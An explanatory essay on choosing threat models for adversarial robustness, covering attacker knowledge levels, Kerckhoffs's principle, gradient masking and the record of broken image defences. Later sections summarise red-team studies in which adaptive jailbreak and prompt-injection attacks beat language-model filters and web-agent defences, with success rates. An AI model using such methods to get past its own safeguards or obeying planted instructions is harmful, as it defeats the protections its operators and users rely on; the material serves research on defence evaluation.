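# Choosing a threat model for adversarial robustness: how much to assume the attacker knows

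## What a threat model says about the attacker

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, spam message, program file or spoken command, that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers have proposed many defences since the early 2010s, but each protects against only some attackers. Calling a model "robust" therefore means little unless its designers also state their threat model. A threat model is the set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities under which they claim the defence works.

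The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda, which surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still reprint. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the values in the picture up or down by .007 on the scale that the image classifier GoogLeNet used internally, which is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. To a person the picture looked the same. GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. They computed the change $\eta$ in one step:

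$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $J$ the loss that training reduces. The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the change. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, such a change moves the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$.

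*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into three parts: the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. In the panda case, the goal was any wrong label. Other attackers need a specific one. A malware author gains only if a malicious file passes as benign, and an intruder at a face-recognition gate must pass for a particular person who has access. The attacker in the panda case could make only a tiny change to each pixel, whereas a malware author may rewrite much of a file as long as it still does its damage. The panda attacker also had complete knowledge of the model, because computing that gradient directly requires the weights. The paper argues that a defence can't be tested scientifically without a threat model. Either no experiment could refute it or any experiment could, since an attacker with no limits could corrupt the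 network's weights.

### Levels of knowledge

From most to least, the usual levels of knowledge are these:

1. White-box access. The attacker knows everything about the model and its defences, including the weights. Where a defence uses random numbers at run time, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, let this attacker know the distribution but not the particular draw.
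2. Knowledge of the defence but not the weights. The attacker knows how the developers trained and protected the model, can train a similar one, and can design an adaptive attack, meaning one made for the particular defence it faces. Carlini and colleagues think it unreasonable to assume any less than this, on a rule from cryptography called Kerckhoffs's principle.
3. Queries that return scores. The attacker submits inputs and sees how confident the model is in each possible label. Comparing the scores of neighbouring inputs gives an estimate of the gradient.
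4. Queries that return only a label. This is less of a handicap than it sounds. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack that used nothing but final labels, and on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, its median squared change per pixel was $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, against $0.75 \times 10^{-7}$ for the best of three gradient attacks.
5. Transfer from a surrogate. The attacker cannot query the target, so they build the attack on a different model, the surrogate, and hope that it also fools the target. It often does, because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes.
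6. No access. The attacker has neither queries nor the means to build a useful surrogate, and can only send an altered input and see what happens.

The order is only approximate in places. Brendel and colleagues rank label-query attacks as needing less knowledge than transfer attacks, because a surrogate usually requires data like the target's training data, while a query requires only an account. Each attacker has something the other lacks, so a partial order, which leaves some pairs of attackers unranked, fits better than a single ranking.

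An oblivious attacker, who does not know that a defence is in place, does not fit a single level of knowledge either. For example, an attacker might have the full weights of a classifier but not know that its owner has put a filter in front of it.

### Why "black-box" and "grey-box" settle so little

Most papers reduce all this to a single label: white-box, black-box or sometimes grey-box. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) complained that authors used "black box" inconsistently and asked them to specify whether the attacker knows the task, the learning algorithm, the architecture and the weights, whether they can send test inputs, and whether they see probabilities or only the chosen class. Usage is still inconsistent. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks, places score queries, label queries and transfer all under "black-box". In *Divided We Fall* (2025), the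 black-box attacker can query the model and does not know whether any defence exists. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images, the black-box attacker is also unaware of the defence but may use the classifier's gradients, which most other authors would call white-box access to the classifier.

The meaning of "grey-box" is even less settled. In *Keep It Real*, a grey-box attacker knows the defence and can run it, but cannot compute gradients through it. *FRAME* (2025), a risk-assessment framework, uses the term for an attacker who knows the distribution of the training data or holds a surrogate dataset. Yet it classes attacks from a substitute model as "black-box", though an attacker needs the dataset mainly to train the substitute. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to supply chains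 and compromised insiders with limited authority. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) used it for attacks computed on earlier versions of the same model, saved during training. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2025), a survey of backdoor defences, uses it for anything that is neither white-box nor black-box. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), both grey-box and white-box attackers have access to "some" of the victim's assets, so the same attacker can fit both definitions.

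From here on, a black-box attacker is one who doesn't have the model's weights and can at most submit inputs and see outputs. The term "grey-box" is best avoided.

"Black-box" and "white-box" each combine two separate things: what the attacker knows about the model and what the deployed interface reveals. Defining the terms more clearly would not fix this. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) gives the example of services that explain their predictions. Such a service may hide every weight and still return, with each answer, the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a linear model, one such answer reveals all the weights. *SoK* also cites an experiment on handwritten digits in which an attacker needed 10 gradient answers to build a copy with 95% accuracy and would have needed 1,000 plain labels. Calling this attacker "black-box" understates the danger, while "white-box" wrongly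 implies that they have the weights. *SoK* covers the theft of models and private data, but the distinction also applies to adversarial examples, since the attack that made a model classify a panda as a gibbon used the gradient.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reached a similar view from 164 attacks on image classifiers. They sort attackers by whether they can query the target, how much information each answer contains, and the quality and quantity of the data they start with. One of their cases is an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, and so can query it without limit but never sees its weights.

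### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the min-max formula

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the attacks a threat model allows, so the figure is meaningful only if the threat model is stated.

The main method for raising robust accuracy is adversarial training: training a model on attacked inputs that are recomputed against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of it in 2014. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work adopts:

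$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Bigl[\, \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \, L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta) \Bigr]$$

In the formula, $L$ is the loss, a number that is large when a model with weights $\theta$ does badly on an input whose correct label is $y$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input $x$, and the $\max$ is the largest loss the attacker can cause with a change from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of that worst loss over pairs $(x,y)$ from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary data. The outer $\min$ means that the developer looks for the weights that make this average as small as possible. Because the $\max$ is inside the $\min$, the developer chooses $\theta$ first and the attacker chooses $\delta$ in response.

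In practice, a program alternates between the two problems. It attacks a batch of training inputs with a few gradient steps, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered batch, then attacks the next batch using the new weights. If the loss were small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, no allowed attack could succeed, whatever the attacker knew. But gradient steps only approximate the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the worst losses clustered tightly, which is good evidence, though not proof, that gradient methods will not find much higher losses.

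### More knowledge never helps the defender

Hold the model, the goal and the allowed changes fixed, and let $\mathcal{A}(K)$ be the set of attacks that someone with knowledge $K$ could carry out. True robust accuracy against that person is

$$R(K) = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}(K)} \Pr\left[\, f(x + A(x,y)) = y \,\right]$$

where $f$ is the model and $A(x,y)$ the change that attack $A$ makes to $x$. A better-informed attacker can always ignore the extra information, so their set of attacks contains the other's, and a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. Giving an attacker more knowledge can therefore never raise true robust accuracy. This is why Carlini and colleagues treat robustness to a white-box attacker as implying robustness to a black-box one, and not the reverse.

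The results of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, follow the expected order. They attacked one adversarially trained network and let every attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The lowest accuracies they measured were:

| What the attacker had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| A surrogate trained on ordinary images | 85.6% |
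| A surrogate trained with the same defence | 64.2% |
| The network itself, weights included | 45.8% |

In experiments, an attack that uses more knowledge of the model sometimes does less damage. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) tested an ImageNet classifier that had been trained against a one-step attack. The classifier got 22.0% of images wrong with no attack, 26.6% under a one-step white-box attack, and 40.8% under the best transfer attack, which used no knowledge of the weights. The explanation is gradient masking. Training had changed the model's loss around each image so that the gradient was a poor guide to damaging changes, even though many such changes were still available to the attacker. An improved white-box attack raised the error to 64.8%, well above the transfer attack's rate.

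The ordering holds for true robust accuracy, but experiments measure only accuracy against the attacks that someone thought to run, which Goodfellow warns is usually an upper bound on the true figure. When black-box attacks beat white-box ones, contrary to the ordering, Athalye and colleagues take it as a reason to suspect the white-box attack. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and better attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, while staying within the threat models stated in the papers.

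Suya and colleagues found a related case, in which attacks that used the model's scores for its top few labels did worse than attacks that used only the winning label, even after they had improved the score-based attacks. Anyone who sees the top scores also sees the winning label, so the shortfall can only reflect underdeveloped attacks. The robustness reported for a given attacker should therefore be the lowest across all the attacks that attacker could run, including those usually associated with attackers who know less.

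### Knowledge and the perturbation budget

People often say "strong attacker" without specifying in which respect. An attacker's knowledge and perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the threat model allows, can vary independently. A white-box attacker may be limited to changing a single bit per pixel, while an attacker who knows nothing may have a budget large enough to succeed without knowledge. Mądry and colleagues point out that anyone who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every picture a uniform grey, which defeats any classifier.

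The min-max formula represents the attacker's budget explicitly, as the set $\mathcal{S}$, but has no symbol for the attacker's knowledge. The inner maximum is taken with full access to $\theta$, so adversarial training in this form assumes a white-box attacker. A developer who wants to plan for a less informed attacker has to change the inner problem, for instance by taking the altered inputs from other models, as Tramèr and colleagues did. Shrinking $\epsilon$ is no substitute, because it limits how much the attacker can change the input but still assumes full knowledge of the model.

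The distinction also matters when judging whether a defence has failed. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence's developers claimed robustness only within a given budget, an attack that exceeds the budget does not break the defence, though it is evidence about how useful the defence is. They concede that restricting attackers to small pixel changes is a poor match for real threats.

### Pessimistic and optimistic assumptions

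An assumption about what the attacker knows is pessimistic if it overestimates the knowledge of the attackers the system will face, and optimistic if it underestimates it. The same assumption can be either, depending on the deployment. Assuming that attackers can query a model but don't have its weights is pessimistic for a malware scanner that no outsider can query, and optimistic for a model whose weights anyone can download.

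A pessimistic threat model risks waste. By the ordering property, robustness claims made under it still hold against weaker attackers, but the developer may have given up accuracy for protection that no attacker tested. The CIFAR-10 network above would have reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, and adversarial training lowered that to 87.3%. An optimistic threat model risks a false sense of safety. An owner who expected only attackers with ordinary surrogates would have counted on 85.6% accuracy under attack, but would have got 45.8% or less once someone obtained the weights.

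## The case for assuming that the attacker knows the whole system

Many security researchers think a defence should hold against an attacker who knows exactly how it works, and that designers should give no credit to robustness that depends on the attacker's ignorance. Several of the firmest advocates of this view have spent years breaking published defences, and the adaptive attacks they called for are now the standard test for new ones. They borrow the rule from cryptography, but most of their evidence comes from machine learning, where many defences have passed their designers' own tests and then failed against people who had studied them.

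### From ciphers to classifiers

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages that armies needed to protect, and an enemy could capture a secret codebook on the battlefield. His second rule was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy, so that its capture would do no harm. His third was that correspondents must be able to change the key whenever they like. Cryptographers now take Kerckhoffs's principle to mean that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, an assumption the mathematician Claude Shannon stated as "the enemy knows the system".

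The principle is based on what happens when a secret leaks, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that enemies always know everything. Many people handle a widely used method, and any of them might take a bribe or lose a device that the enemy can take apart. Once the method leaks, all its users have to replace it, which is harder than replacing a leaked key. Designers should therefore rely on secrets that are few, small and easy to change.

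Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) made the same idea one of their design principles for computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* and called it open design. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* state it as "The design should not be secret."

Carlini and colleagues applied both ideas to machine learning in 2019. Their guiding rule is to assume that the attacker knows everything about how a defence works. Even when the attacker lacks the weights, they assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. They give advice only on white-box tests, because a sound white-box result also holds for every attacker who knows less, including one who learns something after deployment that nobody expected to leak.

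White-box testing is also useful when there is no real attacker, because some people attack a model only to find out how badly it could fail by accident. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A deliberate search using everything known about the model has a much better chance, and withholding the weights would only make that search less effective. If a thorough search finds nothing, that is strong evidence that the model won't fail by chance either.

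### What plays the part of the key

Carlini and colleagues, like cryptographers, accept that a system may need secrets. They would let a designer keep a small amount of information secret, generally on two conditions. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and someone who can query the system must not be able to extract any information about it. A cryptographic key meets both conditions, but it is less clear what in a classifier would.

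A model's weights make a poor secret key. Retraining a model takes far longer than generating a new key, and the new model tends to share the old one's weaknesses. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Mądry and colleagues, attacks built on a separately trained copy cut the defended network's accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%, so they worked on roughly a quarter of the images that the network would otherwise have classified correctly. A sound cipher doesn't have this problem, because knowing one key doesn't help an attacker guess another. The weights also affect every answer the model gives, so an attacker can learn something about them by querying it.

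If the system draws new random numbers for each input, those numbers pass both tests. Carlini and colleagues give them as an example of an acceptable secret, provided the attacker knows the distribution they come from. (A single fixed random vector added to every output fails, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.) But a secret can pass the tests and still not be useful. One defence from ICLR 2018 randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran a stronger attack than theirs and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

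Keeping the random numbers secret didn't help, probably because a classifier has to label ordinary images correctly whatever numbers it draws, so its behaviour can't change much between draws. An attacker needs only an input that works for most draws. A cipher doesn't have this constraint, since decrypting with the wrong key can produce nonsense.

A classifier has no good equivalent of a cryptographic key. This supports the warning against relying on secrecy, because most of what a model's owner can hide is of the kind Kerckhoffs distrusted: large, widely handled and expensive to replace. But it also weakens the analogy with cryptography. Cryptographers can publish everything except the key and still have a secure system, with almost no drawback for its users. A designer who does the same with a classifier has almost nothing left to keep secret, and adversarial training, the main defence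 that still works in that case, lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Kerckhoffs's principle is good guidance on what not to depend on, but it doesn't guarantee that a defence without secrets exists.

### Gradient masking

Many false claims of robustness come from gradient masking. The usual white-box attack changes the input in small steps, using the gradient of the model's loss to increase that loss. If a defence makes the gradient flat, random or misleading, the attack fails and the designers record a high robust accuracy. An attacker who realises this can search for damaging inputs without using the gradient.

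Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a defence's design can cause it, which they call obfuscated gradients:

- Shattered gradients. The defence includes a step with no usable slope, such as rounding, or a calculation so unstable that the computed slope is wrong.
- Stochastic gradients. The defence changes the input or the network at random, so the slope from one run is a poor guide to the next.
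- Vanishing or exploding gradients. The defence chains so many computations together that the slope shrinks to almost nothing or grows without limit.

Some designers have masked gradients by accident and others on purpose. The defence k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input makes the loss jump. Its designers said they meant to invalidate the gradient. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested it in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* because it would have contradicted the common view that masking is a flaw if it had worked.

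The table compares the accuracy that designers reported for three defences that masked gradients with the accuracy that remained after a better attack. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of on/off digits, and PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean the image before classifying it. All the figures are for CIFAR-10, and the attacks changed each pixel value by at most about 8 steps out of 255.

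| Defence | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy after a better attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all plus adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The two combinations with adversarial training are the most worrying, because the added defence made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for adversarial training alone, and adding thermometer encoding lowered that figure by about 17 points. Adversarial training works only if the attacks used in training are strong. Masking weakened those attacks, so the model never learned to resist strong ones.

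Designers can often detect masking themselves. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs besides black-box attacks that beat white-box ones. A one-step attack may do better than one that takes many steps, or random guessing may find damaging inputs that the gradient search missed. An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget should also succeed every time, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with it. The thermometer designers' own results showed a black-box attack beating a white-box one. Their white-box attack left 80% accuracy on the combined defence, while examples transferred from another model left only 67%.

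Masking doesn't explain every failure. Tramèr and colleagues found several defences whose designers had tested them with a search that worked but was aimed at the wrong thing. One detector flagged images that reacted unusually to random noise, as images from standard attacks do. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks, but it caught none once the attackers searched for altered images that also reacted to noise as ordinary images do.

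### The record of broken defences

The best-known tests began in 2017, when Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that adaptive attackers could evade all ten of the methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples. A study by Athalye and colleagues the following year is the hardest to dismiss as a selection of easy targets, because it covered every defence accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness, except two with mathematical proofs. Only two of the nine defences it tested kept their claimed robustness. Both were forms of adversarial training, and one had claimed only about 16% accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget.

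According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they attacked thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, all of them did worse than their designers had claimed, and most added no robustness at all. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas and reported results for every one. The designers had claimed white-box robustness for all thirteen and had tried some adaptive attack on almost all. The researchers' attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried and needed no new techniques. Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence without adjusting it to their own.

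Work on language models has repeated much of this history. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, and prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model will read on another person's behalf. The defences relied on special instructions to the model, additional training, separate filters, or secrets hidden from the attacker. Most of their designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, usually after testing with a fixed collection of old attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence based on additional training had apparently cut the success rate to 2%, but adaptive attacks raised it to 96%. The most resistant filter still let 71% of attacks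 through.

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, so their figures can't be used to rank the twelve defences against each other. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On the subset of cases where they compared the participants with an automated search, the participants collectively beat every defence, and the search succeeded 69% of the time.

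There are two reasons to be cautious about this record. First, only the ICLR study covers a whole group of defences. The researchers chose the sets of thirteen and twelve defences for variety, so the results don't show what share of all published defences would fail. Second, Carlini is an author of all four studies. However, Tramèr and colleagues published their code and sent their results to the designers of all thirteen defences. One group didn't reply, and the rest accepted that the attacks worked.

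The defences that have survived this assumption are limited. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests but scales poorly to large models and doesn't transfer between threat models. The best-known defences with mathematical guarantees typically don't even cover every change too small for a person to notice. In the paper's assessment, no current defence combines scale, guarantees and practical robustness. Assuming full knowledge is therefore a very good way to expose bad defences, but it is less help to someone who has to deploy a system now and must choose among imperfect defences.

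### The oblivious-attacker dispute of 2018

Researchers disagreed most directly about attackers who don't know the defence when they assessed two defences presented in 2018 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Pixel Deflection replaces some pixels at random with nearby ones and then cleans up the resulting noise. The High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser, or HGD, passes each image through a neural network trained to remove adversarial changes. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) re-tested both on ImageNet with a smaller perturbation budget than the original papers had considered, and reduced the accuracy of each to 0%. For HGD, a standard attack on the denoiser and classifier together was enough, without any adjustment.

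HGD's designers had acknowledged that the white-box attacks in their paper "should be called oblivious attacks", using Carlini and Wagner's 2017 definition, because the attacker knew about the classifier but not about the denoiser in front of it. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack must stay within the stated threat model. By that rule, the re-test refuted any claim of white-box robustness but not the narrower claim about oblivious attackers.

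Athalye and Carlini argued that it wasn't worth claiming security only against an oblivious attacker, one who doesn't know there is a defence. Carlini and Wagner had defined this extremely weak attacker only to show that some defences failed even against it. Many earlier defences already stopped oblivious attackers, so another one that did so was no advance. Even a black-box attacker, in the usual sense, may know that a defence is in place and lack only its exact parameters. Any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence and try to get round it.

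For research, the second of these reasons is probably enough, because a test that many weak defences pass can't identify a strong one. The last is a claim about how people behave, and Athalye and Carlini offered no data for it. A company that mostly faces people reusing old attacks might still want a defence that stops those attacks. Even so, by 2019 Carlini and colleagues had taken a harder position, writing that there was "no justification" for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. They added that Carlini and Wagner regretted not making the purpose of their 2017 paper clear, and asked others to stop citing it in support of that threat model.

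### How much the attacker's knowledge adds

Adaptive attacks have beaten defences that stock attacks didn't, but this doesn't prove that knowledge of the system made the difference. People who build adaptive attacks also put in more effort, run longer searches and often get feedback from the target, and any of these might explain why a defence failed. Two newer results help to separate these factors, though neither does so completely.

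Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence against prompt injection that depends partly on the attacker not knowing about a hidden prompt. An automated attack with no knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time. The same kind of attack succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of how MELON works. Secrecy therefore gave some protection, but most attacks succeeded despite it.

The second study, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), comes from a different group and tested defences for web agents, which are models that use websites on a person's behalf. Computer-use agents see only screenshots, while browser-use agents also receive a list of the page's buttons and other interactive elements. The uninformed attacker used fixed deceptive pages designed without knowledge of the defence. The informed attacker knew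 the defence's inputs, instructions and decision rules, but not its weights. An attack succeeded if the agent completed a harmful action, such as downloading a malicious file, before the defence intervened.

Averaging their figures over 11 defence set-ups for browser-use agents, the informed attacker raised the success rate from about 81% to 92%. For 10 set-ups on computer-use agents, it rose from about 78% to 92%. The averages hide a sharp division. Most of the defences barely reduced attacks by the uninformed attacker, who succeeded 89.3% of the time against an undefended browser-use agent and 92.0% against a computer-use agent. Knowledge could add little there. It mattered mainly for the few defences that had been working:

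| Defence and agent | Success, uninformed attacker | Success, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, browser-use | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, computer-use | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense, computer-use | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, computer-use | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction, browser-use | 70.4% | 74.1% |

SnapGuard detects suspicious screenshots, In-Context Defense shows the agent examples of cautious behaviour, and DeAction checks each action against the user's task. SnapGuard best illustrates the danger of testing only against uninformed attackers. It looked like by far the strongest defence in those tests, but nearly all its alarms came from checking a general visual feature of the screenshot rather than from recognising anything harmful. A buyer who saw only those results would have picked SnapGuard and greatly overestimated what it could do.

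The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge either. The informed attacker could also try each page up to 10 times and received feedback after each attempt, while the uninformed attacker got neither advantage. Some of the increase surely comes from those extra attempts. To measure how much, Zhang and colleagues would have needed a third attacker with feedback but no description of the defence.

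### What its holders concede

Athalye and colleagues say that threat models should be realistic and that a defender might keep some things secret. They would assume at least that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can submit queries, but the attacker may lack the weights. This view is more moderate than the strict one, in which the attacker has everything. Kerckhoffs's principle most directly supports the moderate view, and a designer adopts the strict one mainly because weights make a poor secret key.

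One of the ICLR defences rebuilt each image from patches of clean images. After talking to its designers, Athalye and colleagues accepted that it might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know the exact process.

Carlini and colleagues argue that designers who justify a defence on security grounds should model a realistic attacker. They say that someone protecting a spam filter that no outsider can inspect should test it very differently from someone measuring the worst-case behaviour of a self-driving car. They also concede that if attacks are unlikely and the resulting errors would do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. This is close to saying that the right assumption depends on the deployment. The one assumption they insist on in every case is that the attacker knows how the defence works.

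They also don't count on attackers running out of computing power. Athalye and colleagues say that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence computationally secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could defeat it in a day. Breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone can perform, but the defences they tested have no comparable protection.

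### Experts and ordinary attackers

One objection is that most attackers are less skilled than experts such as Nicholas Carlini. A bicycle lock that a professional can open in a minute still prevents many thefts, and a defence that fails against experts with full access might likewise stop most actual attackers. Security engineers call the effort that a protection demands of an attacker the work factor. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* notes that Saltzer and Schroeder included it in their paper, but only as an idea from physical security that applies "imperfectly" to computers.

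Some evidence supports the objection, and part of it comes from the objection's opponents. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are useful because they block some unsophisticated attacks, and they recommend them as one part of a larger defence. SnapGuard cut an uninformed attacker's success rate against browser-use agents from 89.3% to 15.9%, which would be valuable to anyone whose attackers stay uninformed. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they defeated may have merit, though nobody has yet shown it with a strong enough test.

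Expertise spreads more easily in software than in lock-picking, because once one person has built an attack, others can copy it without understanding it. Zhang and colleagues took attack pages that had succeeded against one agent and tried them, unchanged, on two others protected by the same defences. Average success rates ranged from about 84% to 95%, depending on the agent, and the attacker needed no access to the new targets. Some of the original attacks also took little skill, as HGD showed. Most of the web-agent defences failed even against the uninformed attacker, so for those the distinction between experts and ordinary attackers hardly matters.

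It is harder to say how far this applies to a particular deployed system. The studies measure the share of attempts that succeed in a test, not how many attackers a real service faces, how hard they try, or how many give up after a first failure. The image defences were mostly research code that their designers had released and the testers could run as often as they liked, whereas a live service can limit queries, close accounts and change its filters after an attack. The studies are good evidence that a designer's own robustness figure is likely to be too high, but the owner of a service can't use them to work out how many real attacks a flawed defence would stop.

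One of the twelve language-model defences was Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google. Nasr and colleagues got past it more than 90% of the time, but their attack received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outside attacker may not always be able to see.

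## The case for modelling the attackers who exist

A second group of researchers thinks a threat model should start from the attackers a system is likely to face. Several of them work for companies that deal with phishing, spam or malware. They accept that an expert with full knowledge of a system can beat most defences, but they doubt that most systems will ever be attacked by one. They would first ask who wants to attack the system, what those people can do and how much they will spend, and then defend against them.

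### A game that matches no real attack

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". It found much the same rules in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives an ordinary input picked at random, may change it only within a small perturbation budget, and wins if the model gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, knew of no applied project that had used these rules to secure a real system.

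They described attackers by much the same three parts as Carlini and colleagues: goal, knowledge and the actions open to them. They paid most attention to the actions, distinguishing five cases and looking for a realistic example of each:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can see | None found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match that must get past a copyright detector |
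| Any input that would look genuine to a person | A disguise for getting past face-recognition cameras and human guards |
| Any input that carries a certain message or does a certain job | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face for unlocking a stolen phone |

Only the first row resembles the usual rules, and they found no convincing example of it. People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping, and a spammer writes a message from scratch. Being inconspicuous often helps an attacker, because the attack may last longer before anyone stops it. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually make a visible one.

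Gilmer and colleagues also want designers to state whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A defender who moves second can collect examples of the attack and train a new model on them, while one who moves first needs a model that withstands attacks nobody has invented yet. Most papers on defences assume that the defender moves first without saying so, although in spam filtering, for instance, both sides move repeatedly.

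The best example for this case is the stop sign, which papers on defences often use to explain why small perturbations matter. Suppose someone wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction. Altering the sign so subtly that only the cars misread it takes expertise, and the alteration might fail on the real system or in different light. Knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Making the sign detector robust to tiny changes might well make the car less safe if the detector then missed more ordinary signs.

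The same reasoning applies to an attacker who submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this attack easier. It raised the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on unmodified images from 4.8% to 12.7%. An attacker submitting random photographs would therefore need about 21 attempts on average to find an error in the undefended network, and about 8 in the defended one.

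Goodfellow, who wrote the paper with Gilmer and colleagues, took a different view in a passage under his own name. He thought the number of errors mattered less than whether an attacker could find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models, so a model with very few errors could still be easy to exploit. He also thought it usually too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. He and two colleagues had calculated that one defence was worth using only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

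This critique is mostly about what attackers can do, not what they know. Gilmer and colleagues took a fairly moderate view of attackers' knowledge. They thought a social media site might reasonably assume that people uploading banned images don't have its model. It might also assume they can make few attempts, since it may close an account after the first one. They also quoted older advice that designers should rely on very little staying secret, but shouldn't assume attackers have an unrealistic amount of information.

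A more realistic attacker isn't always weaker. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for a dataset of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues that had withstood many white-box attacks within its perturbation budget. When they ignored the budget and required only that a person could still read the digit, they reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the weights, architecture or training data, needed a median of 6 queries to find an error. An attacker who knows nothing about the model can therefore defeat a white-box defence by changing the image in ways its designers excluded from their threat model.

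### Phishing pages, a spam filter and a contest

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of what attackers do. The team came from two universities and from Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence. The idea for the paper followed a research seminar in July 2022, where several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". The team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

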